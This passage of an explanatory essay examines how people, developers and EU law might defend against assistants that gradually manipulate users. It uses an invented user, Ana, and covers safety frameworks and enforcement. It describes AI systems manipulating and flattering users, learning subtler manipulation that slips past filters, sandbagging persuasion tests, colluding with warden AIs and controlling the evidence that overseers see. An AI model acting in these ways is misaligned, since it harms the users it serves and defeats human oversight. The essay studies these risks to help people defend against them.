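Ana could check her assistant's advice with a rival company's assistant, but that one may be unreliable too. The LessWrong post compares today's chatbots to a market of whispering earrings, where most sellers can't be sure what advice their earrings will give and some sell flattery. According to the post, an earring is worth trusting only if it explains its reasoning, keeps the wearer's data private, leaves her more capable when she takes it off, and lets her throw it away. Alexander's earring fails the first and third tests.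 Ana could try the third test by managing without her assistant for a month each year.

Competition between AI companies protects Ana best where the companies' interests differ. A rival company has a good reason to point out that her assistant keeps recommending its owner's overpriced insurance. It has no such reason to tell her to go to choir, because both companies earn more when she stays at home and talks to an assistant.

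Rival assistants may also share faults. Their developers train them on much the same text, often reward them for similar things, and sometimes sell the same model under different names. If three assistants each had an independent 10% chance of slanting an answer in the same direction, all three would do so only one time in 1,000. But if there were a 5% chance that their shared training slanted all of them, Ana would get three answers slanted the same way at least one time in 20, and asking a fourth assistant would hardly help.

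Leading models differ in what they will argue for, though. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for clearly harmful things, such as joining a terrorist group. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

A second AI could also watch the conversation on the user's behalf, as *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes. If the persuader is superintelligent, a weaker warden may not understand what it is doing, and a warden clever enough to understand would need watching too. The two AIs might also make a deal, as the American and Chinese AIs do in "AI 2027".

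Groups can also require more than one person to approve a decision. A software maintainer has already refused an AI agent that tried to pressure him, but a project with only one maintainer relies on him to refuse every time. Suppose a persuader can win over any one person 30% of the time. If three people must agree and each decides independently, the persuader succeeds 2.7% of the time. If the same argument works on all three or on none, the persuader still succeeds 30% of the time.

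The ten-member committee in "AI 2027" gave little protection because Agent-5 controlled the evidence they all saw. The transport ministry could do better by having an engineer rank the railway bids before anyone sees the AI's ranking. This would give the ministers a separate opinion and keep at least one person able to do the work. It would also cost money every year, usually with no visible benefit, so a ministry looking for savings would be tempted to drop it.

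### What developers can change

A developer can make an assistant less manipulative for millions of people at once, including those who would never write rules for it. Sycophancy is the obvious place to start. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training chatbots to bring in other people's perspectives and, before agreeing with users, to ask questions that help them think. For example, Ana's assistant might ask what she would miss about choir.

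Training against manipulation can go wrong. Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot could learn to exploit gullible users, then tried to prevent this by adding more safety training and using other AI models to filter out bad replies before the chatbot could learn from them. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. A filter removes only the manipulation it recognises, so training still rewards the manipulation it misses.

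Removing the reward would be safer. If the company charged Ana a flat fee and didn't train its assistant on how long she talked, the assistant would have much less reason to keep her at home. But the company would give up money, and rivals might not follow.

Developers could also limit what an assistant remembers. An assistant that forgot Ana's moods after each conversation would find it harder to pick the right Thursday. Forgetting would probably weaken its arguments less, since personal details have added little to persuasion in experiments so far. But the assistant would also forget that she is allergic to penicillin, or that she used to see her friends every week. As a compromise, developers could let Ana read and edit the assistant's memory, and keep her health and friendships separate from her shopping. A superintelligence might not need much memory, because it could learn a lot about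 her from a few messages.

Finally, developers can test a model before releasing it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tests for in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps harmful manipulation as an "exploratory" threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to cause severe harm on a large scale. The company may then release the model to the public only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable.

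Google DeepMind (2026) tests models for manipulation by randomly assigning people to an AI told to manipulate them, an AI without that instruction, or no AI. It measures how much people's attitudes and behaviour change, and how often the AI tries to manipulate them. xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

The threshold covers changes that build up "over the course of interactions", so it could in principle include a case like Ana's. But several features make it a weak defence against the machines in the stories:

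- The threshold concerns people who misuse a model. A model with its own hidden aim would fall under a separate part of the framework, which deals with stealth and doesn't measure persuasion.
- For misuse, the framework requires safeguards only before a model goes to outside users. Agent-5 did its first persuading inside the company that built it.
- The company may take into account whether rivals have released equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. One careless company could therefore lower the standard for the others.

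Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft for models capable of manipulation, partly because manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself. Slow harm leaves more time to respond, but it is also harder to notice, so people may not use that time.

The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Tests may also get less reliable as models improve. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, and a superintelligence that wanted to be released could deliberately do badly on the persuasion test.

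### The European Union's ban

Most of these measures are voluntary, but the European Union bans some manipulative AI. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, applies only when several conditions are met, and each is hard to prove when the manipulation is gradual.

| What an authority must show | The difficulty in Ana's case |
|---|---|
| A technique that works below awareness, or is purposefully manipulative or deceptive | The assistant makes true remarks at well-chosen moments |
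| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Each remark affects her judgement only slightly |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | She might have left the choir anyway |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | She has lost evenings and friends, but not obviously her health or savings |

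The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't exclude slow manipulation. *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, expressly includes harms that "may be accumulated over time". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that lawmakers widened the first draft to cover harm to groups and unintended distortion. But it is less clear how a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative if nobody chose it and the assistant picked it up in training. Under the recital, lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and a company could argue that well-timed reminders are just good service.

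Even good statistics might not settle whether the assistant caused Ana's decision. In the invented example above, its remarks raised her chance of leaving the choir within five years from 23% to 73%. Of 100 people like her who heard the remarks, 73 would leave, and about 50 of those would have stayed without them. So if Ana leaves, the chance that the remarks caused her to leave is about 68%. If the remarks had raised her chance of leaving only from 23% to 30%, that chance would be about 23%, although the assistant would still have caused seven in every 100 people to leave their choirs.

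An authority could avoid this problem by showing harm to users as a group, but the Act doesn't specify how many small losses make a significant harm. Suppose an assistant leads each of ten million users to spend one fewer evening a month with friends. Together they lose 120 million evenings a year, yet hardly anyone has lost enough to complain about.

Enforcement has barely begun. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it apply only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that, as of March, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. The Commission can now investigate too, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes, and fines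 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

When the European Commission consulted member states, they said they had too little practical experience to judge whether the ban works. The Commission thinks the ban may already cover the most harmful companion apps, therapy chatbots and addictive designs, and plans to watch them closely. A fine gives a company a reason to look for manipulation in its own products, but it would do little about a superintelligence that had hidden its aims from the company too.

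### What distrust costs

Most advice from a decent assistant is useful, so distrusting all of it would mean losing a lot of good advice. Suppose that 95 of every 100 suggestions would help Ana and five would hurt her. If she ignored half of them at random, she would lose about 47 good suggestions to avoid two or three bad ones. She would benefit only if a bad suggestion did more than 19 times as much harm, on average, as a good one did good. This is unlikely for recipes and train times but quite possible for her savings or her closest friendships, which is a reason to restrict the assistant in those areas rather than everywhere.

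Even in friendships, the assistant's silence can do harm. If a new friend began asking Ana for money the way fraudsters do, her rule on friendships would stop the assistant from warning her. She could allow warnings that come with evidence she can check, but a manipulative assistant would then have a reason to produce many of them.

People who resist AI persuasion also miss true corrections, such as those in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment, where conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs. Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that such conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect probably comes from the evidence and not from special trust in AI. But people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, as Orchinik and Rand note, and some of them hold the beliefs that most need correcting.

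Their warning didn't measurably reduce people's general trust in AI. But they tested it only on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so nobody knows whether it would also lead people to keep false beliefs when a chatbot gives them accurate information. They want future work to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose has a similar drawback, because a health ministry's honest vaccination campaign would have to carry the same notice as a dishonest campaign.

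General distrust could even help a manipulator. If Ana came to believe that newspapers, doctors and rival assistants were all as unreliable as her own assistant, she would have no good reason to prefer any of them, and would probably keep asking her assistant out of habit.
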